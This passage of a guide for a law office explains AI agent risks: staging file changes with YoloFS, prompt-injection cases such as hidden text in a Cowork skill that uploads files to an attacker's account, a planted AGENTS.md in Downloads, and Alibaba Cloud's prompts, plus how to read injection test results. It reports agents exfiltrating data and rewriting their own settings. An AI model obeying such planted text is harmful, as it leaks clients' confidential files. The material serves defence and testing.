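Some storage systems save versions automatically, but they don't separate the assistant's changes from the user's. If a system saves versions file by file, a lawyer who wants to undo the assistant's mistakes has to work out which changes it made. If it saves the whole disk, restoring an earlier version may also undo the lawyer's own work. Many online document services also keep a version history, which helps if the assistant overwrites a contract stored there, but not if it changes a document in a local folder outside the service.

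### Staging and snapshots in YoloFS

Backups and version control can undo changes the agent has already made to the real files. Staging keeps the changes separate until the user accepts them. YoloFS, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, does this for a whole Linux computer by intercepting every file operation between the agent's commands and the disk. By default, it also saves a snapshot of the staged files after each command.

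Suppose the law office ran its assistant on a Linux computer with YoloFS and asked it to correct a hearing date in a chronology saved as a text file in the matter folder. The change would reach the lawyer as follows.

1. The assistant runs a command that opens the chronology for writing. YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and gives the copy a number. In a table that the researchers call the override tree, it notes that the chronology's usual location now leads to the copy. It also adds an entry to a journal, including what that location led to before.
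2. The command writes the new date into the copy. If the assistant opens the chronology again, it gets the corrected version, while the real file still has the old date.
3. When the command ends, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal and gives the assistant a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If a later command changes the chronology again, YoloFS makes a fresh copy, so the version from the snapshot survives.
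5. If the list contains something unexpected, such as a deleted witness statement, the assistant can return to an earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the lawyer can still inspect them and the assistant can go back to them if it was wrong to undo them.
6. At the end of the session, YoloFS works through the journal, compares the result with the real disk and shows the lawyer the net changes. The lawyer can commit them, which puts the corrected chronology in place of the real one, discard them, or leave them staged for later.

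Deletions work the same way. YoloFS marks the file as absent in its table, so the assistant can no longer see it, but the real file stays on the disk until the lawyer commits. The assistant cannot commit its own changes, because YoloFS rejects commit requests from any program the assistant has started. If the computer crashes, YoloFS rebuilds the session from the journal and the staged copies, which are still on the disk.

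Earlier tools offered parts of this. A union filesystem, such as Linux's OverlayFS, also places a writable layer over files and leaves the originals unchanged, and other developers have used it to stage agents' changes. But one layer shows only the combined result of everything the agent did. Undoing a single command requires a new layer for each snapshot, and file operations slow down as the layers accumulate. In the researchers' tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots, while YoloFS ran at the same speed regardless of the number. YoloFS avoids the slowdown by keeping the current state in its table and the history in the journal, which it reads only for a review or an undo.

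Staging would probably have kept the real files intact in all three incidents if YoloFS had been available for those computers. It covers the entire disk, so changes are still staged when an agent follows a link to another folder. The developer would have seen the 48,218 deletions in a list and could have rejected them.

YoloFS is open-source research software that runs on two versions of Linux and works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini. A law office with Windows or Mac computers would have to imitate it by hand. The lawyer would copy the matter folder, give the assistant access only to the copy, compare the two folders afterwards and move the wanted changes into the original. The copy must contain real files, because a link to the original leaves the original exposed. The September developer had also asked for work to be done on copies, but the test copy contained folder links (junctions)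 that led to the live files.

### How YoloFS performed in tests

Zhong and colleagues first tested whether an agent would notice damage it had unknowingly caused. They prepared 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did something destructive. For instance, a command that formatted code also deleted documents. In three projects, the agent could see the danger by reading one short script. In the others, the destructive step was in another script or in a compiled program whose source code was unavailable. The researchers gave the agents no hint to look for damage.

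The researchers ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, using the model Sonnet 4.6, and compared it with three other agents. A second test had 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying, deleting or searching for a file. Some files were outside the project folder or behind links. They counted how often the user had to step in before the agent could continue.

| Agent | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | User interactions per routine task |
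|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid the damage in 8, left it staged for the user in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Failed 10, asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Failed 10, asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | Failed 9, did not run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

With the same model, Claude Code went from failing almost every time to succeeding eight times. It succeeded when the list of changes clearly didn't fit the task. For example, after running a tool that should only have checked code for errors, it found that two files had disappeared, judged this unusual and restored the previous snapshot.

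In the three tasks where Claude Code did not correct the damage, the changes looked plausible. One script copied a project's source code to a new location and then deleted the original. Claude noticed this but accepted it as a normal part of deployment. In the other two tasks, it accepted overwritten settings files as expected results. The real files also survived in these three cases, because the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. But the test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether a person would have rejected the changes, and a lawyer may be as ready as the model to accept a plausible one.

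Codex asked for permission to run every damaging command outside its sandbox, but gave no sign of the commands' hidden effects. The researchers therefore didn't count these cases as successes.

The researchers kept the projects to between 10 and 41 lines of code so that unexpected effects would be easier to detect. An agent might overlook one missing document in a list of 300 legitimate changes. Newer models may also notice more damage without YoloFS, although Guillemot's loss shows that they can still make basic mistakes.

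On the routine tasks, YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code without making it less successful. Codex did equally well on both measures, so the advantage of YoloFS over Codex is the ability to see and undo changes. YoloFS slowed work only slightly. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, it was as fast as the ordinary file system except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

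These tests did not cover conflicting edits in shared folders. If a colleague edits the real chronology while the assistant's version is staged, committing the staged version could overwrite the colleague's work. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts to other systems. The office can avoid most of them by keeping sessions short and committing or discarding changes the same day.

### Emails, passwords and other effects that nobody can undo

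Staging can reverse a change to a file, but not the disclosure of its contents to anyone who has read them. Zhong and colleagues point out that no system can make an agent unread a secret. If an assistant leaks a password, the office can replace it, but if the assistant emails a confidential memo to the opposing solicitor, the office can only ask the solicitor to delete it.

YoloFS therefore checks sensitive file access before it happens. The user can set a rule for a file or folder that allows access, makes it read-only, blocks it or requires YoloFS to ask the user first. A rule for a folder applies to everything inside it unless a more specific rule overrides it. When a command tries to open a file with an ask-first rule, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the file and the requested operation. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access. The rule applies whichever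 command the agent uses, so the office could block a folder of saved passwords once without anticipating every way of opening it.

These rules cover only files on the computer. Actions such as sending an email through a connector, deleting a calendar entry or changing an online database take effect on someone else's server, so YoloFS cannot stage or reverse them. Zhong and colleagues suggest applying the same principles to such systems by showing what the agent did, making it reversible where possible, and stopping irreversible actions before they happen.

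Letting the assistant save email drafts but not send them has much the same effect as staging, with the lawyer's click on "send" as the commit. YoloFS can't stop an assistant that has read a confidential memo from sending the contents through another connector.

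## Recognising the danger of instructions hidden in documents

Backups and staging help less when an outsider writes a document to steer the agent, because the outsider often wants to copy a file rather than change or delete it. The document can look ordinary to everyone who opens it.

### How a document becomes a way in

Documents reach the law office's matter folder when a clerk saves an attachment from the opposing solicitor's email, the client adds papers to a shared folder, or the lawyer downloads a form from a website. An outsider who plants instructions in one of these documents doesn't have to break into the office's computers, because the office expects the document and files it itself.

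A person and an AI model can see different versions of the same document. A lawyer who opens a letter in a word processor sees the fonts, colours and spacing that its author chose, so she would miss a paragraph written in white on a white background. The model often receives only the text that a tool extracts from the file, where that paragraph looks like any other.

The paragraph hidden in the letter has no effect until the lawyer asks for a summary and the assistant opens the letter. The assistant may ignore it, and the success rates of such attacks differ widely between models and tests. If the assistant follows it, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, meaning that it uses the lawyer's permissions to do what the letter's author wants. The lawyer may still get a good summary, with no sign that anything else happened.

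### The Cowork file theft demonstration

The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the whole sequence in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user also uploads a Word document from the internet that is disguised as a skill for property work and contains a passage formatted to be practically invisible.

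The user asks Cowork to analyse the files with the new skill. Claude reads the document, follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest available file to the attacker's Anthropic account. In the demonstration, Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload. The file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers, and the attacker could then question Claude about it.

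Cowork ran its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could contact very few internet addresses. One of them was Anthropic's own API, which programs use to run Claude and store files, because Cowork needs it to function. The API also accepts files for other customers' accounts, and the hidden passage supplied the attacker's access key. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the file's destination, which was on its list of allowed addresses.

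PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, which The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes as Anthropic's weakest model. In a separate test, a user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, sent out customer records by the same route. The tests show that the theft was possible, but PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model.

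The main demonstration somewhat favoured the attacker, because the user wanted Claude to follow the skill and asked for it by name. A user would not normally ask Claude to follow a letter in a matter folder. PromptArmor maintains that an ordinary document, a web page or a connector could have carried the same passage. Rehberger's earlier test supports this, at least for documents, because the user in that test asked only for a summary.

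### Rehberger's earlier report and Anthropic's fix

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the route through the API before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, published on his blog Embrace The Red in October 2025, describes an attack on Claude's chat application, which had recently gained the ability to contact the network while running code. When a user asked Claude to summarise a malicious document, Claude retrieved the user's last conversation, saved it as a file and uploaded it to the attacker's account. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it for some time until Rehberger found a version that worked again. A few refusals are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist the next attempt.

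Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a matter of model safety. On October 30, Anthropic said that closing the report had been a process error and that such reports were in scope. Rehberger proposed that Claude's sandbox be able to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Willison (2026) summarised PromptArmor's disclosure on January 14, in a post also titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The route was still open then, eleven weeks after the report. Anthropic had told users not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor quoted Willison's objection that it isn't fair to ask this of people who don't program. It also pointed out that Anthropic was encouraging users to let Cowork organise their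 desktops, where many people keep sensitive files.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison described as newly published on May 30, 2026, explains how the company closed this route. A program inside the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to the API and passes on only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The result is close to what Rehberger had proposed.

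The fix blocks one route for theft, but Claude can still read a hidden passage and may still follow it. Anthropic concluded that each permitted address gives the agent every function available there, including functions nobody had in mind when approving it. Rehberger had likewise suspected that other permitted addresses might allow similar thefts. Anthropic's account also concerns the version of Cowork that ran on the user's computer, so the safeguard may not work the same way for a lawyer whose tasks now run on Anthropic's servers.

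### The instruction file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the firm's software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a software package that security researchers had already identified as malicious. The agent was following an instruction in AGENTS.md, a malicious plain text file in the Downloads folder.

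Developers use files with this name to give coding agents standing instructions for a project. An agent loads the file when it starts work in the folder and treats it as guidance from the user. The attacker therefore did not need to disguise instructions as data. The text did not need invisible formatting either, because the file looked like a long set of ordinary engineering guidelines with the harmful request near the end.

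Forever Security stopped the installation before any code ran. Nobody knew who had put the file in the Downloads folder, or how. The firm showed that a website can save a file there under a name the site chooses, without a click from the user. But Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, points out that the firm only demonstrated this route, so this file may have arrived another way. David adds that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking by default but show a download notification, while Brave asked the user first.

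*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) distinguishes the original find from the tests the firm then ran itself. In those tests, Codex followed the attacker's file in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malicious package. It also changed its own settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in unrelated folders would run the attacker's command too. The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. That file led it to redirect its traffic and reveal the user's login token in about half of attempts.

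Cornelißen (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so the company has a commercial interest in the danger. It reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. These customers are companies, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all users do this or that half of all sessions start there.

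The firm also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Markovic explains that Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, which include Downloads once the user has worked there. The firm's argument is debatable, because OpenAI could presumably exclude folders that websites can write to. Cornelißen found no statement from either company by October 27.

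An office that uses one of these agents should start it in a dedicated folder outside Downloads. A subfolder of Downloads isn't enough for Claude Code because, according to Cornelißen, it also reads AGENTS.md files in the folders above the one where it starts, unless Anthropic's equivalent, CLAUDE.md, is there. If a client sends a folder of papers, someone should check it for files with either name before an agent opens it.

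### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

Text that steers an agent can also come from a supplier the user has good reason to trust. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, a program for managing cloud services through typed commands. After about an hour of normal use, some requests began returning a long block of English text instead of the usual answer.

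The text contained requests for the agent to supply the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the public internet address, and the agent's own name, model, current task, operating instructions and list of tools. The agent needed none of this to do what the developer had asked. The developer supplied none of it and posted the text on a Chinese forum in the first days of December 2026.

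Alibaba Cloud confirmed on December 2 that it had sent the text. It said that frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered a control against automated abuse, and that it would have used the details only for security. It also said that it would take such measures in future only with conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer return them as prompts.

The company blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer received the text in reply to a single request, as long as it carried the official tool's exact identifier. The earlier hour of heavy use may have affected how the service treated the account. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had returned the data, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

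The developer had checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own address. A certificate identifies the sender, but the sender's text may still be unsafe to follow. In the access inventory, replies from an online service therefore belong under text from outsiders, even if the office pays for the service.

### How common such attempts are

Nobody has published a rate that a law office could use to estimate how likely its next letter is to contain hidden instructions. The available counts mostly cover websites and software projects, and some count vulnerabilities rather than attacks.

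*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes one such count by an Israeli startup. Its researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 files written for AI systems to read. Of these files, 120 (about 1.5%) pointed to a software package or web address that nobody had registered. Anyone could register such a name and supply whatever an agent then fetched from it. The researchers registered a few and offered harmless test packages. Within an hour, a machine that had run one contacted their server. The 120 files look more like neglect by the site owners than the work of attackers.

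The security firm Tenet tested a similar weakness with fake bug reports. It identified 2,388 organisations with an exposed address for submitting error reports to Sentry, a service for tracking software faults. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, AI agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code during a trial that ended on June 17, 2026. This is better evidence than a laboratory test because the agents belonged to real companies with their own settings, but it doesn't show how many criminals have tried this attack.

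There is less evidence of real attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) mentions that white-on-white text, an old trick for misleading search engines, had turned up in a US court filing. These reports are enough to take the danger seriously, but not to estimate how often it occurs in legal correspondence.

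### Demonstration, attempt and confirmed loss

Reports of prompt injection often describe demonstrations, attempts and confirmed losses in the same alarming terms. In a demonstration, researchers test whether an attack works, using their own data or harmless code. In an attempt, someone aims instructions at real users' agents for a purpose other than testing. A confirmed loss requires evidence that an outsider obtained data or money, or did damage.

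| Case | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat application, October 2025 | Demonstration | Rehberger controlled both the user's and the attacker's accounts |
| Comet's calendar invitation | Demonstration | Researchers sent the invitation and reported the flaw |
| Cowork's property folder, January 2026 | Demonstration | PromptArmor staged the theft |
| Fake bug reports, June 2026 | Demonstration | Real companies' agents ran the researchers' test code |
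| Unregistered names in files for AI | Demonstration | The researchers' packages only contacted their server |
| Payment instructions on websites, July 2026 | Attempt | Zscaler found the text on real websites |
| File in a customer's Downloads folder, October 2026 | Attempt | The package was malicious, but Forever Security blocked it |
| Tests on Codex and Claude Code that followed | Demonstration | The firm ran them itself |
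| Alibaba Cloud's prompts, December 2026 | Attempt | The company admitted sending them, and nobody has shown that it received data |

None of these cases involved a confirmed loss. This is only limited reassurance, because victims may never notice a theft that leaves the original file in its folder. Anthropic warns that when planted text makes an agent send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. Before the fix to Cowork, Anthropic's servers could not distinguish such an upload from any other customer's.

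### What a user or administrator can notice

The clearest sign of hidden instructions is a step that doesn't fit the task. An assistant asked to summarise a folder shouldn't need to upload a file, change its own settings, install software or collect details about the computer. In the Cowork demonstration, the user could have expanded an entry in the conversation and seen the upload request. But the entry contained code, which many lawyers couldn't interpret, and by the time anyone had read it the file might already have been uploaded. A user who sees an unexplained step should stop the session before investigating.

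An attack leaves some traces, and Cornelißen advises users to look for instruction files they didn't create, unfamiliar connectors in Codex's settings and an unknown server address in Claude Code's. Anyone who finds such an entry should remove it and replace the agent's login credentials. If function-color is installed, the user should treat the whole computer as compromised. An unexpected download notification is also worth checking before an agent next works in the download folder.

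Administrators have more tools, but each has gaps. Antivirus programs look mainly for harmful code and may not flag plain text. Google Cloud describes a settings file for a programming project that antivirus engines failed to detect for several days after someone submitted it to a public scanning service. A Mandiant analyst later confirmed that it was malicious. In Cowork's original design, the virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the computer's security software, although administrators could retrieve event logs afterwards. Anthropic can have a second, smaller model inspect what tools return before the main model reads it, but doesn't consider this a perfect defence.

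Looking at a document before giving it to the assistant catches only careless attacks. The lawyer can make some invisible text readable by copying the document into a plain text editor, but reading every page twice takes time and leaves little use for a summary. The check also fails when the harmful passage is in plain view and sounds routine. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests in which agents followed instructions placed among the normal steps of a software setup guide and sent out private files.

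An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed how well routine wording can deceive people. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. The employee pasted it into Claude Code, although one of its setup steps would send the employee's stored cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. This was a direct injection, since the text arrived as the user's own request. Direct injection otherwise matters little to the law office because a lawyer has no reason to trick the assistant, but a lawyer could easily paste in a prompt that someone else wrote.

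## Reading the published results of prompt-injection tests

Developers measure how often an agent follows hidden instructions once it reads them, but nobody knows how many letters in a law office's post contain such instructions. Developers report an attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks, or of tested scenarios, in which the attacker's goal is reached. A scenario is one staged task with a planted attack, such as summarising an inbox in which one email tells the agent to send the others to a stranger. Testers can apply this definition in different ways, so rates for the same model can vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, 2026, reports rates from 0% to about 33% for this one model.

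### What a rate depends on

Anthropic ran its own tests of Opus 5 in three settings: coding, screen control (computer use) and browsing through Cowork. The results below are from tests with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successes without safeguards | Successes with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
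| Screen control | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

Counting successful attempts can give a very different picture from counting the scenarios in which an attack succeeded. Attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate in coding (0.56% of 8,000 attempts) and screen control (0.54% of 2,800). But the roughly 45 coding successes were spread over 13 scenarios, while all 15 screen-control successes were in one, so the coding weakness is much more widespread. The scenario count also depends on the number of attempts, so 11 of 129 browser scenarios after ten attempts each can't be compared with 13 of 40 coding scenarios after 200.

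Results also depend on the type of attacker. Testers can replay a fixed set of known attacks, but Anthropic warns that a model may resist familiar patterns and still fail against new ones. An adaptive attacker revises each attack after seeing how the model responds. For coding and screen control, Anthropic used Shade, an automated adaptive attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. In screen control, Shade practised directly on the test scenarios. In coding, it used what it had learned from attacking earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might achieve a success rate above 0.56%. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained a model to attack its other models because the latest ones had "saturated" the common tests, meaning that they scored too well for the tests to reveal much.

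Results from one setting don't carry over to another. Against Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in coding and 29.7% in the browser. Extended thinking cut the older Opus 4.8's rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser the rate was higher with extended thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). None of the three settings matches the law office's assistant, which reads local documents and reaches a mailbox through a connector.

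"Safeguards" also means different things in different parts of the table. In coding and screen control it means probes, which check what tools return for planted instructions. In the browser it means auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Auto mode reduced the number of browser scenarios in which Opus 4.8 failed from 81 of 129 to one, a far better result than Opus 5's without safeguards. Probes alone helped Opus 4.8 much less in screen control. The attack success rate per attempt fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from seven to eight.

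Cowork always runs probes, even with auto mode off. Anthropic left probes without auto mode out of the browser test because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest setup. A lawyer who uses Cowork without auto mode therefore can't rely on the test's result of zero.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

The same system card compares developers on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. In 28 scenarios, contest participants looked for attacks that would make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or make a payment. The testers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across models. The score is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

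The probability that a prompt injection would succeed against Opus 5 was 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, it was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. It was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna) for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models.

Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, although it tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. It also cautions that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because contest participants developed the attacks against that model. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could do by adapting to Opus 5.

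OpenAI's own tests ranked its three models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's benchmark, on which Sol was the most robust. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, hidden instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. A buyer who compares a figure from one test with a figure from the other could easily pick the weaker model.

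### Newer models and other developers

Opus 5's figures are more than four months old. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and its system card has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz lists in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, followed on November 17. An office that runs one of these models should look for results for that exact model, since a newer or more capable model isn't always more resistant to prompt injection. Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5, yet only 0.93% of browser attempts succeeded against it without safeguards, compared with 3.70% for Opus 5.

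OpenAI sometimes reports robustness instead of attack success. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection in October. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded. The indirect score is the one that matters to the law office, but a sales brochure could truthfully include only the direct score.

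In February, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer that publishes injection results broken down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are averages over attempts in its own test environments, so they cannot be compared with Anthropic's scenario counts or with the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a better place to compare developers, because Gray Swan runs the same tests on each new release it covers. The tracker includes version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, with results added as recently as December 2. It also reports results from public contests. In the November contest, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These are not injection rates, because Gray Swan's contests also collect jailbreaks, in which users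 try to get a model to break its own rules.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A small rate can add up. If each hostile document succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success among *n* documents is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A single attack attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. At that rate (*p* = 0.5%), the probability that at least one of a hundred hostile documents succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, it is about 18%. Only hostile documents that the assistant reads count towards *n*, so for an office that receives one a year, *n* is 1 for that year, however many ordinary letters arrive.

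Results for Opus 4.6 from February 2026 show that assuming independent attempts can be badly wrong. VentureBeat reports that when the model was controlling a screen, with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

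This is probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. The figures of 78.6% and 57.1% equal 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests that this test had 14 scenarios, like the one for Opus 5. If three of them were impossible to break and each attempt at the other 11 succeeded 22.7% of the time, the average success rate for one attempt would be 17.8%. After 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker would almost certainly have broken those 11 and none of the other three, which gives 78.6%. The real scenarios probably varied more than this, but the example shows how a moderate average can hide the difference between safe tasks and unsafe ones.

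In general, if scenario *i* has its own success probability *p*ᵢ, the expected share of *m* scenarios broken after *n* attempts on each is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

This is lower than the simpler formula's result for the average probability whenever scenarios differ and the attacker tries more than once, and otherwise the two are equal. Opus 5's screen-control results are consistent with this. If every attempt had an independent 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would be expected to break about nine of the 14 scenarios within 200 attempts, but broke only one.

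A law office repeats much the same task every day, so if that task is easy to attack, the average rate greatly understates the office's risk. In the one scenario where Opus 5 failed, 15 of 200 attempts (7.5%) succeeded. At that rate, ten hostile documents have a 54% chance of at least one success, compared with 5% at the average rate. An attacker who learns from failed attempts could do better still.

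### Is the problem nearly solved?

In August 2025, Schneier wrote that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Less than a year later, Opus 5 with auto mode resisted all 1,290 attempts in Anthropic's browser test, even though the testers had selected environments in which the model always saw the attack. Anthropic also points out that its test attackers have advantages that real ones usually lack. They can practise on the exact scenarios, and nobody investigates when they fail. An attacker writing to a law office may not know which assistant it uses, and risks getting caught with each failed letter.

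These results are good evidence that some products now stop most attacks of the kinds their developers test, but much weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who picks a particular target and invents a new attack. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to scenarios similar to the tested ones and to attackers who stop after ten attempts.

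Test results can change greatly when a new attacker tries, as they did for Claude Code's auto mode. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, in which auto mode resisted the attacks in all ten runs of 72 scenarios. Rehberger, who had earlier found the upload route later used against Cowork, then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time. His sample was small, but even a few successes would show that the 0.00% attack success rate from the first test was not an upper limit.

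PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the firm reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. The firm works on AI vendor risk, so it benefits if buyers worry about their suppliers. Still, long tasks with many documents resemble a lawyer's work more closely than most coding tests do.

A supplier may also cite the thousands of attacks its own testers have found and fixed. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection may be the same attack repeated, so the number of distinct attacks is more informative than the total.

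For the law office, the determined attacker matters more than the average one. The opposing party in a lawsuit may have a lot to gain from one confidential memo, knows who will read its letters, and can send several over the life of a case. Published attack success rates are useful for choosing between products, but they aren't a strong enough reason to let an assistant send email unsupervised when it has access to a folder containing the other side's letters.

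### What to ask a supplier

A buyer should ask for results for the exact model and product being sold, with the safeguards that will be on by default in the buyer's account. The supplier should be able to say when it ran the test, how many scenarios and attempts it used, and whether the attacker could adapt. The buyer should also ask for the attack success rate in the worst scenario, because an average can hide it, and ask what the attacker achieved there, because adding a word to a summary and emailing out a client file may each count as one success.

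It helps to know who designed the attacks and who decided whether they worked. In Anthropic's browser test, a program inside each environment checked the outcome, which is more reliable than asking a model whether it was fooled. If the supplier has no figure for an assistant that reads documents and uses a mailbox, for example because it tested only coding, the buyer should treat the attack success rate for that use as unknown.

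### A harmless acceptance test

The office can also test the assistant in its own setup before giving it real papers. The test should use the office's accounts and invented documents, and someone should first check that the supplier's terms allow testing.

1. Create a folder for an invented client, with the same kinds of file as a real matter. Put a different made-up reference number in each file. If one of these numbers later turns up in an email or another folder, it shows which file leaked.
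2. Set up the assistant with the model, safeguards and permissions planned for real work, but connect it only to the dummy folder and a test mailbox. Make sure that it can't reach any real client's papers or contacts.
3. Ask for a summary and a draft email several times, with nothing planted in the files. Compare the folder and mailbox before and after each run. This catches ordinary mistakes, such as a changed contract or the wrong attachment.
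4. Openly ask the assistant to do each thing that its settings should prevent, such as emailing a dummy memo to a second test address or deleting a dummy file. The harness should block the action. If the model merely declines, the limit remains untested, because the model may agree next time.
5. Add a sentence to one dummy letter asking for a harmless extra step, such as creating an empty file with a particular name. Ask for a summary again, and then look for the file instead of relying on the assistant's account of what it did.

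Step 4 is the most informative part for an assistant with fixed limits. If the harness blocks an action even when the lawyer asks for it directly, a hidden instruction can't trigger that action through the same tool. The result doesn't cover other tools that could have the same effect, so the office should repeat the step for each write entry in its access inventory.

Step 5 can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out. If the file appears even once, the assistant acts on requests in other people's letters, and the office should not let it send or delete anything unsupervised. If the file never appears in 20 runs, the true rate for that sentence could still be as high as about 14%, at the same 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. Even then, a skilled attacker would write a more persuasive sentence. The office should keep the dummy folder,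 separate from its real matters, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or someone adds a connector.

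## Limiting access and keeping document text from choosing actions

Limits that the harness enforces do better on the acceptance test because they hold regardless of what the model has read. The most familiar limits restrict which files, programs and network addresses the assistant can reach. But the assistant needs some access to do its job, and a document it reads can still influence how it uses that access. Some newer designs therefore also try to prevent document text from determining which actions the assistant takes.

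### Folder limits and default settings

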